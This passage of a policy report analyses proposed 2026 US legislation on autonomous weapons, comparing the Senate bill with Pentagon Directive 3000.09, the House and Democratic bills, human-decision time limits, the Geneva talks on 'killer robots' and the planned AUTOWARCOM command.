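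Accounts also differ on what the Senate committee proposed. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon would have to create the command, while Inside Unmanned Systems says the Pentagon would decide. The second account has better evidence because it quotes wording about "permitting" the command. If the negotiators dropped the provision, Trump could still create the command under his existing powers, but Congress would lose a chance to set limits on it.

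### What the Senate bill would add

Much of the bill would write Directive 3000.09 into law. Hegseth can rewrite a directive but not a statute, so this matters even where the wording is nearly the same. The table compares the directive with section 1647 of the bill, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", with no definition | The same phrase, with two levels based on risk |
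| Supervision | Controls must show operators what the weapon is doing | Personnel must also "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons |
| Stopping a weapon | It must stop or ask an operator if it can't keep to its limits | Operators must also have a way to intervene, with qualifications |
| Target records | No specific duty to keep them for each attack | Data on the target, the software's logic and the operator's actions |
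| Senior reviews | Three officials approve at each of two stages | One official verifies at each stage, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs; the result lasts three years |
| Tests | Realistic tests, with the independent office overseeing selected programmes | Similar tests, with the independent office responsible for every weapon covered |
| Incidents | No central register | A register of failures and near misses |
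| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one |

The target records would be most useful after a mistake. Investigators could see what the software had recognised and what the operator had done, instead of trying to work it out from wreckage. But jamming could prevent an attack drone from sending its record, and the bill requires records only "to the maximum extent practicable".

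The register would follow the model of aviation safety, in which pilots report near misses as well as crashes. Units would have to report an autonomous weapon that selected a target its commander did not intend, even if it never fired. Operators would also get a way to report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal. Near misses are usually much more common than deaths, so engineers could find a fault before it killed anyone. However, the bill doesn't require the Pentagon to publish any of this internal register.

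The bill would make the independent test office responsible for a covered weapon "regardless of the acquisition pathway". A service could then no longer avoid scrutiny by choosing a faster buying route, a loophole that worried the office's staff. But after its recent cuts, the office may not have enough staff for this. The bill also sets no maximum error rate.

Its rules would cover weapons and also AI software that helps validate a target, decide whether to attack it, locate it or set the conditions of the attack. That software probably includes parts of Maven, which the directive does not clearly cover.

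Two other sections deal with problems from recent cases. Section 1653 would require exercises that test whether commanders can question and override software, and reviews that can identify the people responsible for each use of force. Section 1650 would make suppliers clearly cite sources for their AI's output, which might have exposed the error about the Chinese ship sooner.

### Where the bill is looser than it looks

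The bill tries to define human judgment, oddly, by how much risk a weapon poses to people if it fails. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate or high risk. Neither level specifies what a person must do, so a commander still wouldn't know whether it was enough to study a valley, set a time limit and launch. The main practical difference between the levels is that Level 2 weapons must meet the full list of test standards.

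The senior reviews would start earlier, before prototyping, and each weapon would need a new review every three years. But the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, could do the verifying, or Hegseth could name someone else. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to withhold approval. That official is more likely to ask, as Senator Gallego did, how an ally would react to a weapon.

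The bill requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that designed a drone to fly without a radio link could argue that supervision was not appropriate to the design. Another passage requires that operators keep a means to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways, and it does not include those qualifications. Pentagon lawyers would have to reconcile the two passages.

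A gap in the bill's definition of an autonomous weapon could matter more. Under the directive, a drone is autonomous if an operator tells it to attack tanks and it then picks which one, because the operator has named only a general class of targets. The bill would not count a weapon as autonomous solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and follow "a target class designated by a human operator", but it doesn't define terminal guidance. This would exclude few weapons if the term means only the last few seconds of flight, but many of the drones that most need the bill's safeguards if it includes searching a wood for tanks that have scattered.

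The Senate bill also exempts supervised weapons that fire at equipment to stop a sudden or massed attack. It exempts them from the senior reviews and from its own rules on human judgment and testing. The directive exempts similar weapons from the reviews only if they defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, and the bill drops that condition. Nothing in section 1647 may prevent the rapid deployment of AI-based weapons in a "national security crisis", a conflict or a war. The bill does not specify who decides that there is a crisis.

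*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) concluded in July that the measures before Congress left important gaps in the protection of civilians. The exceptions support that view, but the records, the register and the wider testing duty would still go beyond what the directive now requires.

### The House version and the Democratic bills

The House committee's bill was shorter than the Senate's and would impose fewer duties. It mainly told the Pentagon to update its own policy directive, which Trump had already ordered it to do. The bill listed many of the same issues as the Senate's but gave officials more freedom to decide how to deal with them, according to the Arms Control Association. It would cover more software, however, because an amendment included AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including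 operational planning and the choice of weapon.

The Senate text came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, all Democrats, introduced separate proposals. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

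It also left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Under the committee's text, software could still recommend which cities or missile silos to strike, as long as a person decided to launch. The ban also would not cover software that warns of an attack, such as the Soviet system that gave Stanislav Petrov a false alarm. A president with minutes to act might rely heavily on such a warning, so a ban limited to the final decision leaves much of the danger.

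### A legal minimum for human involvement

Some advocates want Congress to set a minimum standard that the Pentagon could not weaken through interpretation. ARI, the advocacy group, would require that a person be involved in lethal decisions and have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision was also meant to keep people in charge of lethal force. The committee adopted his phrase "ultimate human responsibility", but its definition again includes the power to stop a weapon only where that suits the weapon's design.

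There is a good operational argument for a minimum delay. A weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill friendly troops, alert the enemy or lead an ally to stop the United States from using its base. A short delay gives the crew a chance to notice something the software has missed, and sometimes gives the software time to correct itself, as the Patriot system might have done before the 2003 Tornado shootdown. A law would also make every manufacturer build in the necessary controls from the start, which matters because a unit can't easily add them during a war.

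Five seconds might not have saved the Tornado, though, and more time alone does little to help a person who has bad information. The officers who approved the Minab target had far longer than five seconds. To be useful, a rule setting a minimum time would also have to specify what the person sees, such as a recent image and the source of the identification.

### When the attack is too fast or the link is gone

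The usual objection is that a fixed rule would fail when soldiers most need the weapon. Suppose that 20 missiles skimming the sea appear 25 kilometres from a warship, flying at 300 metres a second:

25,000 metres ÷ 300 metres per second ≈ 83 seconds

20 missiles × 5 seconds = 100 seconds

One operator who had to approve each shot would run out of time before reaching the last missile. Three operators could finish in about 35 seconds if they divided the work perfectly, but the interceptors also need time to fly. Requiring approval for every shot would therefore put the crew at risk, even though the incoming missiles carry no people. The Senate bill's exemption for supervised defence against equipment covers this case, and a stricter law could keep a narrower version of it.

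Jamming is harder to accommodate. If a person has to approve the attack during the flight, a drone that loses its link can't complete the attack. The wasted drones may not cost much. Sixty drones at $5,000 each would total $300,000, well below the price of one $2 million missile. But the targets would survive, and if those were ships carrying an invasion force to Taiwan, the consequences could be enormous.

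Congress could require, at a minimum, that a person select each target or specific group of targets before a drone loses contact with its operator. A jammed drone could then finish its attack on a tank that an operator had marked, as drones in Ukraine already do, but it could not search for a new target. Lawmakers could add an exception for objects that are clearly military and easy to recognise, such as warships in a defined area of open sea. The military would still lose the ability to send unconnected drones over land to hunt for moving targets. That would be a real loss, but testers would also find it harder to show that mistakes are rare in this use than in any other.

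### The agreement in Geneva

Governments have discussed similar limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the November 2026 conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

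On 21 November, after overnight talks, a UN conference on "killer robots" agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, described this as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument, as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. Under the previous mandate, from 2023, experts were to work out only the elements of an instrument, so drafting one is progress. But an "instrument" can be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, and the governments have not decided which they want.

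About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The report attributes the weaker outcome to Russia in particular. ABC News reports that the United States and Russia both want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to ban those that target people or have effects users can't adequately predict. It would allow others but limit their targets, area, duration and scale, for example by letting them attack only military objects in places without civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

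### What international rules could require of the command

A treaty would bind AUTOWARCOM only if the United States joined it, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The United States has accepted the convention's ban on blinding lasers, but it stayed out of the treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which other countries negotiated outside the convention. Supporters of binding rules could do the same if the Geneva talks fail. The United States and Russia could not veto the resulting treaty, but they probably would not join it.

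Such a treaty could still affect the command through US allies. If Japan or the Philippines joined, it might refuse to host certain American drones or take part in operations that used them. The command would then have to base those drones elsewhere or keep versions that wait for an operator's approval.

Because the Geneva process needs American agreement, any text it produces will probably resemble Directive 3000.09, with legal reviews, realistic tests and limits on time and area. That would change little for the command, though it would set similar standards for other militaries. Binding rules on the Red Cross model would restrict the command much more. It could probably still use supervised guns against missiles, but it could not send drones to hunt soldiers and would have to keep drones that choose their own targets away from towns.

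Neither kind of agreement would be easy to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for approval, because the difference can be a software setting. Target records would be better evidence, but governments are unlikely to hand over classified combat data, so an agreement would rely heavily on each country's reports about itself.

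A treaty is also unlikely to arrive in time to shape AUTOWARCOM's early decisions, so the command would choose its first drones under American law and Pentagon policy alone. The command is due to begin operating in October 2027, while the Geneva drafters have until 2028, and ratification would take longer.
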